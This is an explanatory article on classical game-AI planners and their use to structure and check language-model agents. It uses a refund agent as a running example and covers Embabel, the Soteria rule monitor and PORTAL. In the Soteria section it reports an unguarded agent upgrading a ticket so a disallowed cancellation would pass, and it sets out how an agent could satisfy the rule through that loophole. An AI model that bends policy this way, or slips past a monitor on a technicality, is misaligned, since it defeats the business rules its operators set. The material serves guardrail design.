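To plan refunds, the agent needs an action called AutoApprove, in which the store's software approves a small claim without a manager. The developer describes the actions as follows:

| Action | Precondition | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LookUpOrder | None | OrderFound | 1 |
| AutoApprove | OrderFound, and the amount is at most $100 | Approved | 1 |
| AskManager | OrderFound | Approved | 5 |
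| IssueRefund | Approved | Refunded | 1 |

The costs express the developer's preferences rather than dollar amounts. In this case, the developer prefers that the agent avoid taking up a manager's time. The $100 limit is a procedural precondition because no action can make a claim smaller.

For a $60 claim with the goal Refunded, the backward search produces four partial plans:

| Partial plan | Cost so far (g) | Unmet conditions (h) | f |
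|---|---|---|---|
| IssueRefund | 1 | 1 (Approved) | 2 |
| AutoApprove, IssueRefund | 2 | 1 (OrderFound) | 3 |
| AskManager, IssueRefund | 6 | 1 (OrderFound) | 7 |
| LookUpOrder, AutoApprove, IssueRefund | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The search extends the plan containing AutoApprove because its f is 3, and adding LookUpOrder completes that plan at a total cost of 3. The planner never extends the plan containing AskManager. For a $250 claim, AutoApprove fails its check, so the lowest-cost plan is LookUpOrder, AskManager, IssueRefund, at a cost of 7.

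The planner needs the amount before LookUpOrder has run, so it has to use the figure in the customer's request. If the customer claims $60 but the order is for $250, the harness must update the amount and check the remaining steps again. AutoApprove's precondition then no longer holds, so the planner has to make a new plan.

The $100 rule is a precondition rather than a cost because it must never be broken, and costs only express preferences. Suppose the developer allowed AutoApprove for every claim but set its cost to 20 for claims above $100. The planner would normally choose AskManager, which costs 5. But if no manager were available, AutoApprove would be the only way to reach the goal, and the agent would approve the $250 claim itself, just as a soldier without cover attacks in the open.

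#### When an action fails

Suppose the agent is working on the $60 claim. LookUpOrder succeeds, but the approval software returns an error. The harness records that AutoApprove is unavailable for this claim and calls the planner again. OrderFound is already true, so the new plan is AskManager, IssueRefund, with a total action cost of 6. The developer didn't have to write a transition from AutoApprove to AskManager. The planner found AskManager because it has the same effect as AutoApprove.

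If the harness didn't record the failure, the planner would start from the same state as before and choose AutoApprove again. An agent with a planner can therefore get stuck in a loop too.

If the manager refuses, no valid plan remains, and the harness can switch to a less important goal, such as CustomerInformed, which ReplyToCustomer achieves. A rejected payment also leaves the agent without a plan, because only IssueRefund has the effect Refunded. In the behavior tree, a rejected payment of $60 could lead the agent to ask a manager for approval it didn't need. The planner wouldn't include AskManager in this case, because Approved is already true.

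### Carrying out a plan with three states

A planner only produces a list of actions, so F.E.A.R. still needed a state machine to carry them out. The machine had three states. Goto moves a character to a destination, Animate plays an animation, and UseSmartObject, which Orkin regards as a special version of Animate, plays an animation specified by an object's entry in the game's database.

When an action runs, its code chooses one of these states and fills in the details. The Flee action selects Goto with a safe destination, and reloading a weapon selects Animate with the right movement. Dozens of actions can share the same few states because the logic for moving between them is now in the actions' preconditions and effects instead of the state machine.

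The character follows the plan until it is complete, it becomes invalid, or another goal becomes more relevant. In the last two cases, the program abandons the plan and makes a new one.

### What planning gave Monolith

Orkin illustrates the main benefit with three characters that have the same two goals, Patrol and KillEnemy. The designers changed only the list of actions available to each character. The soldier patrols the warehouse and shoots when he sees the player. The assassin runs through it cloaked, sticks to a wall, then jumps down and attacks with his fists. The rat patrols but cannot attack, so its planner finds no plan for KillEnemy and it keeps patrolling.

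This separation made late changes easier. Near the end of development, Monolith created a new enemy, a flying drone, by combining the ghosts' actions for moving through the air with the soldiers' actions for shooting. To make soldiers hit a nearby player instead of wasting bullets, the team added one action, because the goal KillEnemy already existed. Orkin also says the lights from the earlier game would now be easy to add. A programmer would write an action that turns them on and make light a precondition of Goto, so every plan that involved walking into a dark room would include turning on the lights.

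The best-known example of replanning involves a blocked door:

1. A soldier sees the player in an office and plans GotoTarget, Attack.
2. The player slams the door and holds it shut, so the path to the target becomes invalid.
3. A different goal, getting through the door, becomes the most relevant. The soldier kicks the door, but it stays closed, and the program records that it is blocked.
4. KillEnemy becomes the most relevant goal again, and the planner returns the same plan as before, GotoTarget, Attack.
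5. The program that finds routes now avoids the door and leads the soldier around the building to a window. He dives through it and attacks.

The search over actions produced the same two-step plan both times, and the pathfinding program found the route through the window. The behavior depended at least as much on the record of the failed attempt, which every part of the system could use, as on the search.

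Planning also produced behavior nobody had intended. Soldiers outside the blast radius of a grenade turned their heads to watch it land. They were too far away for the actions for escaping danger to apply, so the planner chose LookAtDisturbance, an action Monolith had written for suspicious noises. The team was pleasantly surprised, but a designer of payment software would want to know about such a substitution in advance.

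### What planning did not do in F.E.A.R.

The planner couldn't compare two weapons or decide which of two enemies to attack first, because the array had only one slot for a weapon and one for a target. Separate programs made those choices and passed the results to the planner.

Monolith also programmed squads separately. A coordinator regularly grouped nearby characters and could give each squad one of four simple behaviors, such as having one soldier shoot while the others moved to cover. Each soldier weighed the coordinator's orders against his own goals, so he might run from a nearby grenade instead of obeying.

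The game contained no code for flanking, although players saw squads flank them. When a soldier lost his cover, the coordinator sent him to another covered position. If a wall blocked the way, he went around it and sometimes came out beside the player. The last survivor of a squad would call for reinforcements. The call had no effect, but players assumed that the next enemies they met were the reinforcements. One player was impressed that soldiers followed each other's orders, although the program chose the dialogue after it chose the actions. The game's reputation is therefore weak evidence of how much its planner could do.

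Orkin had earlier written that GOAP guarantees valid plans, so a character will never, for example, fire a weapon without drawing it first. The guarantee covers only requirements that a designer has written down. In F.E.A.R., a plan could validly have DrawWeapon and GotoTarget in either order, but Monolith wanted characters to draw first. To enforce that order, the programmers had to add stricter preconditions, which made the actions harder to reuse. A valid plan can also start from wrong information, for instance if a character's senses have missed something.

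### How long real plans were

In *Game AI Planning Analytics*, Jacopin (2014) recorded the plans that three shooter games generated during play. F.E.A.R. used GOAP, while Killzone 3 and Transformers: Fall of Cybertron used hierarchical task network planners, which use predefined ways to break tasks into smaller ones.

| | F.E.A.R. | Killzone 3 | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time recorded | About 3 h 45 min | 13 min | 35 min |
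| Plans | 6,679 | 2,349 | 8,751 |
| Actions per plan, average | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Different actions used | 55 | 44 | 137 |
| Share of all use due to the most common fifth of actions | 86% | 80% | 82% |

Most GOAP plans had only one or two actions. A single plan, going to a place and using an object there, made up 2,355 of the 6,679 plans in F.E.A.R., or 35%. Jacopin asks whether a game should search for such a plan every time instead of storing it in a table. Half of the actions in F.E.A.R. occurred at most 22 times in almost four hours, and he questions whether rare actions were worth developing.

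The recordings also showed unnecessary planning. The planner made 393 plans for one rat and kept going long after the player had left it behind in a tunnel. Similar logs can help agent builders find needless planning, which costs money if each plan involves calls to a language model.

More surprisingly, Jacopin found no clear relation between an action's cost and how often characters used it. This doesn't show that costs are useless, because they matter only when several actions could achieve the same effect. Prévost and colleagues, who include Jacopin, report that in a given situation the plans in such shooters had only one suitable action for each effect. If so, costs seldom affected which action the planner chose.

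F.E.A.R.'s planner was mainly a good way to organize many short behaviors. These recordings give no evidence that the game succeeded through long chains of reasoning, though they cover only certain levels of three shooters, and the Killzone sample is very short.

Keeping plans short also made planning faster, because the time A* needs can grow exponentially, in the worst case, with the number of actions and the length of the plan. Prévost and colleagues put the planner's share of computing time at less than a tenth of the interval between two frames, or under about 1.7 milliseconds at 60 frames per second. They say this is enough for about a dozen characters.

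Their own planner can handle millions of characters per frame in an abstract test because it accepts only a narrow class of problems. Each action must have one effect, no two actions may have the same effect, and actions may depend on each other only in ways that never require repeating an action in a plan. These limits leave the planner few choices. The refund agent, as written, doesn't fit them because AutoApprove and AskManager can both approve a $60 claim.

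### Designers who could no longer predict a character

A designer can predict what a character will do next by following a state machine's transitions, but a planner's choice depends on all the available actions, their costs and the current world state. Aversa, who writes about game AI, lists this loss of control as one of GOAP's three main drawbacks, along with its difficulty and its demand for computing time. Artar's thesis on game AI describes GOAP as "barely controllable but highly expandable" and behavior trees as the opposite.

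Some developers object to any behavior they did not plan. The trade site Game Developer reports a talk in which Sunshine-Hill argued that developers should know exactly why their characters act as they do, and that players should find the characters believable rather than surprising. By contrast, GDC Vault's description of a 2015 lecture says that the studio behind Tomb Raider would show how it debugged GOAP behaviors that were "often novel or unexpected".

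Girard (2021) gives the fullest account, in *Postmortem*, of GOAP in two games by Ubisoft Quebec. The studio replaced a handful of huge state machines with GOAP for Assassin's Creed Odyssey, then used the planner again in Immortals Fenyx Rising. The team expected designers to lose the "total control" they were used to, but considered this acceptable if the planner handled some of the complexity. The new system made debugging much easier because a change to one type of character no longer broke another.

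It also meant that the developers spent more time finding out why something had not happened than why something had. An action might be missing from a plan because a precondition had failed or because another plan had a lower total cost. Finding the reason by stepping through the planner's code was slow, so Ubisoft logged everything the planner tried, and later also why it had not considered certain actions.

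Another problem was that the lowest-cost plan is often the same one. A character that always chose the same sword swing looked broken or stupid to players, even if the swing was the best choice. For Odyssey, the team added a random amount to the cost of each action. This became unreliable in Immortals because the planner recalculated costs at every step of the search, so the same action could have different costs in two plans it was comparing. The team replaced most of the randomness with a cost that depended on how recently the character had used the action.

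Ubisoft also kept part of its old state machines. Each character was still in an investigating, searching or fighting state, and the planner received only the actions for that state. This was mainly for speed, but it also limits what a character can do. The refund agent could use the same method to keep payments out of every plan while a fraud check is open, by not giving the planner IssueRefund during that time.

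The designers' complaint is mainly about the order of actions. A developer can't easily list every plan the refund agent might make, especially after adding more actions, but can see from the table that only AutoApprove and AskManager produce an approval. For many business tasks, checking such limits is more important than predicting the exact sequence.

### Hierarchical task networks

Designers sometimes want one particular sequence of actions. Orkin encountered this at Monolith and concluded that writing an unbreakable group of actions would be much simpler than forcing the order through preconditions and effects. Hierarchical task networks (HTNs) are built around such groups.

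*Exploring HTN Planners through Examples* (Humphreys, 2013) describes two kinds of task in an HTN. A primitive task is a single step that a character can carry out, such as uprooting a tree. A compound task is a larger task, and the designer writes one or more methods for breaking it into smaller ones. The planner starts with a compound task and applies methods until only primitive tasks remain, which form the plan.

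For refunds, a developer could write one compound task with two methods:

```
HandleRefund
├─ Small claim (amount at most $100)
│  └─ LookUpOrder, AutoApprove, IssueRefund
└─ Large claim (amount above $100)
   └─ LookUpOrder, AskManager, IssueRefund
```

Teaching slides from Linköping University, *Hierarchical Task Networks* (2018), point out that such a planner uses only the methods it has for a task and "will not try arbitrary actions". It doesn't check a separate goal, because the methods already imply one. The developer can therefore see both possible sequences for a refund before the agent runs.

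Several studios adopted HTNs. The video series AI and Games describes how High Moon Studios used GOAP in its Transformers games, and Jacopin's recordings show that Fall of Cybertron had an HTN planner. Guerrilla, the studio behind Killzone, built an HTN planner into its game engine. Verweij (2024) says in *HTN Planning in Decima* that the planner drives the characters' high-level decisions, and Game Developer reports that Horizon Zero Dawn uses it. Orkin also considered HTNs better suited to squads, whose members act at the same time. Hoang, Lee-Urban and Muñoz-Avila used HTNs to coordinate teams of computer-controlled players in Unreal Tournament.

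Cartier (2011) compared a state machine, GOAP and an HTN in a shooter and found that the two planners made the character less reactive than the state machine did. GOAP produced slightly better behavior than the HTN, but the HTN was easier to build.

If AutoApprove fails on a $60 claim in the refund agent, GOAP can use AskManager instead because it has the same effect. The HTN has no method for a small claim that needs a manager, so it finds no plan until the developer writes one. A store that wants to review every sequence before the agent uses it may consider writing these extra methods worthwhile.

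## Planners that direct language models, and models that choose goals for planners

The planners in F.E.A.R. and Assassin's Creed Odyssey arranged actions that ran as ordinary code. Developers who add language models can divide the work in different ways. In the agent framework Embabel, a planner orders the steps and models do the work inside them. In a 2025 study of characters in a fire emergency, a model chose the goal and a planner found the actions. In Soteria, a research system from November 2026, a model writes the plan, and a program checks it before and during the run.

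### How Embabel infers a plan from data types

Embabel is a framework for Java and Kotlin. Its co-creator Rod Johnson also founded Spring, a widely used Java framework. InfoQ's *Embabel Agent Framework Reaches 1.0* reported the first full release in August 2026. The details below come from the manual for version 0.3.3, so some may have changed.

Embabel infers most of an action's preconditions and effects from the code, whereas programmers at Monolith wrote them by hand. Every action is a method, a piece of code that takes inputs of certain data types and returns a result of a certain type. The action can run only if its inputs exist, so their types become its preconditions. Its effect is that an object of the returned type exists. Embabel keeps these objects on a blackboard, where later actions can use them.

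Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes an amusing text about a person's horoscope and the news. It has four actions:

- extractStarPerson takes the user's message, and a model returns the person's name and star sign as a StarPerson.
- retrieveHoroscope takes the StarPerson, and an ordinary web service returns a Horoscope.
- findNewsStories takes both objects, and a model with web tools returns RelevantNewsStories.
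- writeup takes all three objects, and a model returns the Writeup, which is the goal.

The planner works out this order with the A* algorithm, without the developer writing it down. It can do this because each action needs something that an earlier one returns. Developers can add conditions that types can't express, such as an issue's urgency score being above 0.5. They can also give each action a cost between 0 and 1. An action runs at most once per run unless the developer allows repeats.

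Embabel carries out only the first action of a plan, then checks all conditions again and makes a new plan. If an action returns nothing or a model keeps producing unusable output, the new plan has to reach the goal another way. For example, a developer can require that a customer's age is at least 18. If the model returns a lower number, Embabel sends it the error and requests another answer. If that answer is also invalid, Embabel makes a new plan. When no plan exists, the process is "stuck". The developer can write a handler that adds information to the blackboard and restarts planning.

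Developers assign tools to individual actions rather than to the whole agent. In the horoscope example, the model that looks for news can search the web, but the model that writes the final text has no tools. Each action can also use a different model, such as a cheap one for routine steps.

### The refund agent in Embabel

The refund agent needs six actions in Embabel:

| Action | Needs | Returns | Who does the work |
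|---|---|---|---|
| ReadRequest | CustomerMessage | RefundRequest | Model |
| LookUpOrder | RefundRequest | Order | Code |
| AutoApprove | Order of at most $100 | Approval | Code |
| AskManager | Order | Approval | A model describes the case, and a manager decides |
| IssueRefund | Order and Approval | Payment | Code |
| ReplyToCustomer | Payment | Reply | Model |

The goal is a Reply. The developer gives AskManager a cost of 0.5 and AutoApprove a cost of 0.1.

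For a $60 claim, the first plan includes AskManager, even though the claim doesn't need a manager. Embabel treats a condition about an order as false until an order is on the blackboard, so AutoApprove is not yet available. After LookUpOrder returns the $60 order, Embabel plans again and switches to AutoApprove because it has a lower planning cost. The planner therefore never has to rely on the amount in the customer's message. For the $180 coffee machine, AskManager stays in the plan.

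No model can call IssueRefund because it is an action, not a tool. The planner can't use it without an Approval. If the manager refuses, AskManager returns nothing and the process is stuck, so the developer needs a handler that, for example, passes the case to a staff member.

The planner also leaves out any action that the goal doesn't require. If the store adds a CheckForFraud action that returns a FraudReport, the agent will never run it unless another action needs that report. The developer can fix this by adding FraudReport to the inputs of IssueRefund. Embabel's *Choosing a Planner* describes the same problem with optional research, which GOAP skips because it is not part of the lowest-cost plan.

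Embabel therefore offers other planners. One always runs the available action with the highest value minus cost. Another, called Supervisor, lets a model choose every action. The documentation calls GOAP "deterministic but rigid" and Supervisor "flexible but non-deterministic", and advises against Supervisor when a company needs reproducible runs or a strict order of steps.

### Closed and open modes

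A program can start an Embabel agent directly. If a user makes a request in ordinary language instead, a model first has to interpret it, and the developer chooses how much this model decides.

In closed mode, the model picks one agent from those the company has installed. If it picks the refund agent, the planner can use only that agent's six actions. In open mode, the model picks a goal, and the planner looks for a way to reach it. *Core Concepts*, a page from the project's wiki, explains that open mode draws on all the goals and actions on the platform. In both modes, Embabel selects nothing if the model's confidence is below a threshold, which is 0.6 by default.

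Open mode can combine actions that different teams wrote for different purposes, which makes it more flexible but harder to check. Suppose the marketing team has an action that approves gift vouchers and also returns an object of type Approval. The planner matches inputs by type, so it could use the voucher approval to pay a refund. The store can prevent this by giving refund approvals their own type, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and it can appear when another team adds an action, even if the refund agent hasn't changed.

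### What Embabel's makers claim and what anyone has measured

Johnson and colleagues claim that the planner lets an agent perform tasks nobody programmed, by combining known steps in a new order. The Devnexus abstract for Johnson's talk *Hands-on Embabel* claims that deterministic planning makes work with language models more predictable.

Some benefits follow directly from the design, such as preventing a model from calling IssueRefund. The planner also works without a language model, so it should normally return the same plan for the same blackboard, actions and costs. However, planning is not strictly deterministic if several actions take and return the same types, according to a reply to a user in *Clarification on Planning Logic and Maven Central Plans*, a discussion on the project's website. Models also write much of what is on the blackboard, so two runs with the same request can differ.

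The manual, the documentation and InfoQ's report contain no measurements of whether agents built with Embabel complete more tasks, make fewer mistakes or cost less. They also mention no controlled comparison in which the same models attempt the same tasks with and without the planner, so these benefits remain claims by Embabel's makers.

### A model that chooses the goal

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *LLM Reasoner and Automated Planner*, reversed this division of labor. They wanted characters for firefighter training that behave plausibly without a designer writing a decision for every situation. In their test scene, a person called Peter is inside a burning car, and a fire extinguisher and a safe zone are nearby. A character can move, pick up or drop an object or person, and use the extinguisher while carrying it.

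At each update, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It reads the state of the simulation and lists the goals that are currently possible. Programmers wrote five general goals: do nothing, save someone, put out a fire, heal someone and call the firefighters.
2. It describes anything new in plain sentences, such as "There is a Fire", and adds them to the character's memories.
3. If there is a new memory, a language model reads the memories, a short description of the character's personality and the numbered list of goals, and chooses one.
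4. If the goal or the situation has changed, a planner called Fast Downward finds a series of actions.
5. The character carries out the next action.

Each goal has two forms. The model receives a phrase such as "Take Peter out of the fire", and the planner receives a formal condition that Peter is in the safe zone. The model can't invent an impossible action because it never names actions, and the planner doesn't have to decide whether saving Peter matters more than putting out the fire.

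The model was a small version of Mistral that ran on an ordinary gaming computer and answered in about half a second. That is too slow to run on every cycle of a game, but the program calls the model only when the character notices something new.

Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir wrote five personalities: the person in the car, a bystander, a paramedic, a firefighter who put people first and one who put fires first. They tested them in nine scenarios with one, two or four characters. The characters consistently tried to rescue Peter or help in some other way. For example, a bystander alone at the scene called the firefighters.

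The personality descriptions only partly determined these choices. The firefighter who was supposed to put out fires first usually did so but sometimes saved Peter instead. The paramedic and the bystander also chose the rescue, contrary to their descriptions. The bystander became cautious only after the researchers wrote a much stricter description that ruled out any dangerous action if somebody more qualified was there. This is a serious fault in a training exercise, because an instructor may need a bystander who stays back.

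Puerta-Merino and Sabater-Mir demonstrated the approach but reported no success rates and did not compare the characters with ones that used a behavior tree. They hoped the characters could handle situations the developer had not foreseen, but the model could only choose among goals that programmers had written, by judging which mattered most.

In a refund agent with the same design, the model would choose between goals such as Refunded, Replaced and CustomerInformed. The customer's comment might lead it to choose Refunded, but the planner would still include AskManager in the plan for a $180 claim. But if the customer wanted a replacement and the model chose Refunded, the planner would produce a valid plan for the wrong goal.

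### How rare this pairing is in games research

Mian and colleagues sorted 42 papers on game characters by system design. They counted 17 that combine a language model with a planner but only one, the job fair simulation MetaAgents, that combines a language model with GOAP.

The 17 are also less like GOAP than a reader might expect from the label. In Mian and colleagues' examples, the planner is usually a language model itself. In DEPS, an agent for Minecraft, a model divides a task into smaller goals and writes a new plan whenever one fails. There is no search algorithm to guarantee that the steps fit together. Mian and colleagues also counted only one combination with a behavior tree or state machine, although they list two papers for it.

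The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, because Mian and colleagues searched three databases for work published up to February 2026 and did not cover industry reports or preprints outside those databases. The fire study is not among their 42 papers. Still, there is little evidence from games on whether this pairing works better than either part alone, especially as 16 of the 42 papers have no baseline. Mian and colleagues nonetheless consider hybrid designs the clearest path to commercial use.

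### Soteria: rules that a program can check

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from customer service. It describes an agent in which a model writes a plan for each request and a program checks the plan against two kinds of specification.

A tool contract has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. For example, a payment tool might require a positive amount and promise to return a confirmation number. A policy specification is a rule about the whole trace, which is the list of tool calls with their inputs and results. In this notation, the refund agent's main rule would be:

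∀c: IssueRefund with amount(c) > 100, ∃c′: AskManager such that c′ ≺ c, order(c′) = order(c) and result(c′) = approved

In words, before every refund above $100, a call to AskManager for the same order must have returned an approval. The symbol ≺ means "happens before".

Rules can also restrict where a value comes from. For instance, a rule can require the refund amount to depend on the result of an earlier order lookup, so the model can't make it up. The model could still refund twice the price, since that amount also depends on the lookup, so the developer can add a condition that the refund equals the price in the lookup result.

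A language model drafts the contracts and rules from the company's policy documents, and people check and correct them. This process took He et al. a few hours for each of their three test domains and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules.

#### Checking the plan before the run

The model writes its plan in a small programming language as a guarded transition system, which is similar to a state machine with variables. Each transition has a guard and can make at most one tool call. The plan can't contain loops, and every path ends in success or a safe stop.

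Soteria translates the plan into logic and passes it to Dafny, a program that proves properties of code. Let Σ(s) be everything that is known about the plan's variables in state s. After each tool call, Soteria adds the tool's postcondition to Σ. Dafny then checks three things:

- **Contracts.** Whenever the plan calls tool a under guard g, the tool's precondition holds: Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ pre(a).
- **Progress.** The agent can reach every state, and at least one guard always lets it continue: Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.
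- **Policy.** Every possible path to an end state obeys all the rules.

In one of He and colleagues' examples, the model plans to look up a flight reservation, check that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours and cancel it. The airline also requires a check that the customer has not already flown part of the trip. Dafny finds that no path through the plan contains this check, so Soteria rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool.

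The model then receives an explanation and can try again up to eight times. It can build on tested sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations. On the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed with sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the best one and relies on checks during the run.

#### Checking each call during the run

A model also carries out the plan and may depart from it, so before every tool call, a monitor adds the proposed call to the trace and checks the rules again. If the call would break a rule, the monitor blocks it and returns the reason to the model. The model also receives the remaining steps of the plan, so it has a way to continue.

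In normal operation, the model can make calls that aren't in the plan as long as they break no rule. If a customer who is canceling one reservation asks about another, the model can look it up. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, so it would block this harmless lookup.

Some rules require the agent to follow one action with another, such as rereading a file after writing it. A monitor that only blocks calls can't make the agent do this. Soteria checks before the run that the plan includes the required action, and at the end that the agent has carried it out.

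### What Soteria did to task success

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks included 50 conversations with simulated airline customers and 114 with customers of an online store. The other 43 came from Toolathlon, a test of long tasks involving files, documents and terminal commands. The comparison agents received the same policies as text, either with no guardrail or with one of three existing guardrail systems.

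No run with Soteria broke a specified rule. The best of the other systems avoided violations on 93% of tasks. The table shows the results for the two Claude models. The second column counts only tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule, so both counts are the same for Soteria.

| Test and model | No guardrail, completed | No guardrail, completed within the rules | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
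| Airline, Opus 4.6 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Airline, Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| Store, Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Store, Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% |
| Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |
| Toolathlon, Haiku 4.5 | 16.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |

On customer service tasks, Soteria improved both safety and task completion. The largest gain was with Opus in the store, mainly because Opus made required changes to orders more often. Without a plan, it made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, and it often gathered all the information and then handed the customer to a person. With Soteria, it made the change in all of these tasks.

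On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the number of tasks the Claude models completed, while completion stayed the same or rose slightly for the other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Opus finished 13 of the 43 tasks without a guardrail, but followed all the rules in only 5 of those 13. With Soteria, it finished 8. Many of the rules concern careful work with files, such as looking at a folder before writing to it. If breaking such a rule does little harm, a user may prefer 13 finished tasks to 8.

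With Opus, an airline task cost $0.80 on average with a guardrail, up from $0.32 without one, because the model wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan was enough, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 with the guardrail.

#### How much the checked plan contributed

He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks. With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4-mini completed 44% of tasks within the rules. Checking the plan raised this to 46%, sub-plans to 50%, and the monitor to 60%. With Gemini, the figures were 32%, 32%, 38% and 62%. Proving a plan correct therefore helped little while the model could still ignore it. He and colleagues did not test the monitor without a plan, so it is unclear how much the plan helped the model recover from blocked calls.

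In a repeat of the airline test, with five runs on GPT-5.4-mini and only three attempts at each plan, Soteria averaged 50.8%. AgentSpec, an existing system that checks written rules during the run but has no plan, averaged 48.0%. Their uncertainty ranges overlapped, which is a reason for caution about small differences on this test. Soteria was clearly better at following the rules, with no violations compared with AgentSpec's average of 4.4 per run.

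The perfect record is also less surprising than it sounds, because the evaluation counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforced. While auditing the results, He and colleagues corrected some rules and added missing ones. A rule can still leave a gap. In one of their examples, an unguarded agent upgraded a ticket to business class so that the customer could cancel it, which the airline's policy does not allow. Soteria's eligibility rule requires an earlier lookup that shows, for example, a business-class ticket, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the ticket, looking it up again and then canceling.

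### When a declared effect is false

A planner treats every effect as certain. In a game, this is usually reasonable for an action such as reloading a weapon, because ordinary code makes the change. If a language model performs the action, the effect the developer declared is only an assumption about what the model will do.

In Embabel, the effect of AskManager is that an Approval exists. If the developer lets a model fill in the Approval from the order's history, the model may mistake the customer's comment for a manager's decision, the same mistake that could put a false approval on the behavior tree's blackboard. The false Approval has the right type and passes validation, so IssueRefund can run. Replanning after every action doesn't help, because the planner's input is the same as it would be after a real approval.

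A missing result is much easier to deal with. Before running a plan, Embabel's planner checks that it reaches the goal by simulating it with the actions' declared effects, which are sometimes deliberately optimistic. If an action can return one of several types, the planner counts all of them as effects, although the action may return only one. Embabel detects the difference after the action has run and makes a new plan. This is safe as long as the action can't do damage in the meantime.

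Soteria's proofs also depend on this kind of assumption, and the Soteria paper states openly that they assume accurate contracts. If the contract specifies that AskManager returns "approved" only after a manager has approved, Dafny will accept a plan that relies on this. If the tool instead accepts the customer's comment as approval, the payment will pass both the proof and the monitor.

Soteria checks postconditions after each call. If a cancellation tool returns a reservation that is still active, the run stops, because the contract was wrong and the proof is no longer reliable. When a step relies on a model's judgment, the plan can include a condition that the answer must meet. In one example, a model selects flights, and code checks that it has chosen at least one and that each has enough seats. The code can't determine whether the customer would like the flights. If the model's answers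 keep failing the check, the run stops.

The developer of the refund agent can go through the steps in the same way:

| Step by a model | What code can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ReadRequest | The order exists and belongs to this customer | The customer wants a refund and not a replacement |
| AskManager | The manager's own account recorded the approval | The model described the case to the manager correctly |
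| ReplyToCustomer | The message went out and contains the right amount | The rest of the message is true |

The check for AskManager partly closes the gap in the earlier example, because the harness would create the Approval from the manager's record instead of from a model's answer. But if the model tells the manager that the coffee machine arrived broken when the customer just disliked it, the approval is real but based on false information. To help prevent this, the store could also show the manager the customer's original message.

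The fire study largely avoids this problem because its model performs no steps. The simulation carries out the actions, and the program reads the actual state at every update. If the character fails to put out the fire, the fire is still there at the next update.

Errors also add up over a plan. If each of the refund agent's three model steps is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all three are right about 86% of the time. A planner that minimizes cost doesn't account for this by itself, but a developer who has measured the reliability p of each step can set that step's cost to −log p. Adding these costs corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one most likely to succeed. If a model reads order numbers correctly from messages 90% of the time and a web form gets them right 99% of the time, their costs are about 0.105 and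 0.010, and the planner will use the form. The harness still has to check the result of each step before taking an action that can't be undone.

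## Control structures written by language models

Soteria's model writes a new plan for each request, and a program checks the plan and monitors its execution. Language models can also write whole behavior trees and state machines, which ordinary code then runs. This saves designers much of the work, but then nobody on the development team has chosen the exact structure that controls the agent.

People can read and test a behavior tree that the model finishes before the run, but branches the model adds during the run take effect moments after it writes them, leaving little time for review.

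### PORTAL: behavior trees for thousands of shooters

*Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) describes PORTAL, a system developed at Tencent that writes behavior trees for computer-controlled players on Yuan Meng Star, a platform with tens of millions of user-made games. Training a separate agent for each game would take far too long, and language models are too slow to choose every move. The paper mentions language model agents for StarCraft II that needed up to seven hours for a match. PORTAL's language model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, therefore runs only outside the game.

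The model writes each tree in a small language with four kinds of node: selectors, sequences, conditions and tasks. A simple tree for a shooter looks like this:

```
Selector
├─ Sequence
│  ├─ EnemyInView?
│  └─ Shoot a random visible enemy
└─ Sequence
   ├─ NoEnemyInView?
   └─ Move to a random enemy's location
```

Some tasks are ordinary code. Others are very small neural networks that each learn one skill, such as moving to a place while avoiding obstacles. The language model arranges these tasks but doesn't write them.

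PORTAL improves a tree in a loop:

1. A designer describes the desired behavior. The model writes the tree one level at a time, starting at the root, and gives a reason for each node.
2. A program converts the tree into a file that the game server can load immediately.
3. The characters play, and the game records numbers such as kills, deaths and completed objectives.
4. A program turns the numbers into text. A second model, which can interpret video, watches a replay on a map and rates five aspects of the team's tactics, such as coordination and control of territory.
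5. The first model reads this feedback and revises the tree.

PORTAL can also generate several trees at once and keep the highest-scoring ones for the next round. It makes no calls to the language model during play, so the finished tree runs as fast as one written by hand. Designers can request a change in plain language and try it in the game within minutes.

In two runs that optimized the time between kills, most trees approached the best possible score after several rounds. The best trees did about as well in early rounds as in later ones, so the feedback seems to have helped mostly the weaker trees. The ratings of tactics also rose, but they are weak evidence of better play because they came from the same kind of model that had supplied the advice.

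The "thousands" of games are shooters on a single platform. Xu and colleagues show two of their trees in nine games each and report that broader internal tests agreed, but they could not publish more for copyright reasons. Their results are mostly curves and videos. PORTAL is good evidence that a model can write working trees for commercial games, but it doesn't establish that they are better than a designer's, because it doesn't compare the two.

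PORTAL needs a game in which to test its drafts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Tree Generation with LLM-MCTS-BT*, instead have a language model rate each draft for qualities such as safety and correctness, and a search algorithm selects which draft to develop further. On 40 household tasks in ALFWorld, the resulting trees completed 82.5% when the model had information about the surroundings and 75% when it didn't. The best simple prompt, which included an expert's solution, reached 70% and 65%. Rating drafts this way avoids failed trial runs, but a model may approve a tree that would fail in practice.

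### Checking the form of a tree

Developers check generated behavior trees before running them, because a bad tree can lose a match in a shooter or break something when it controls a robot. Checks are most needed when small models write trees as free text. These trees often fail to load, according to *ORDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot planning.

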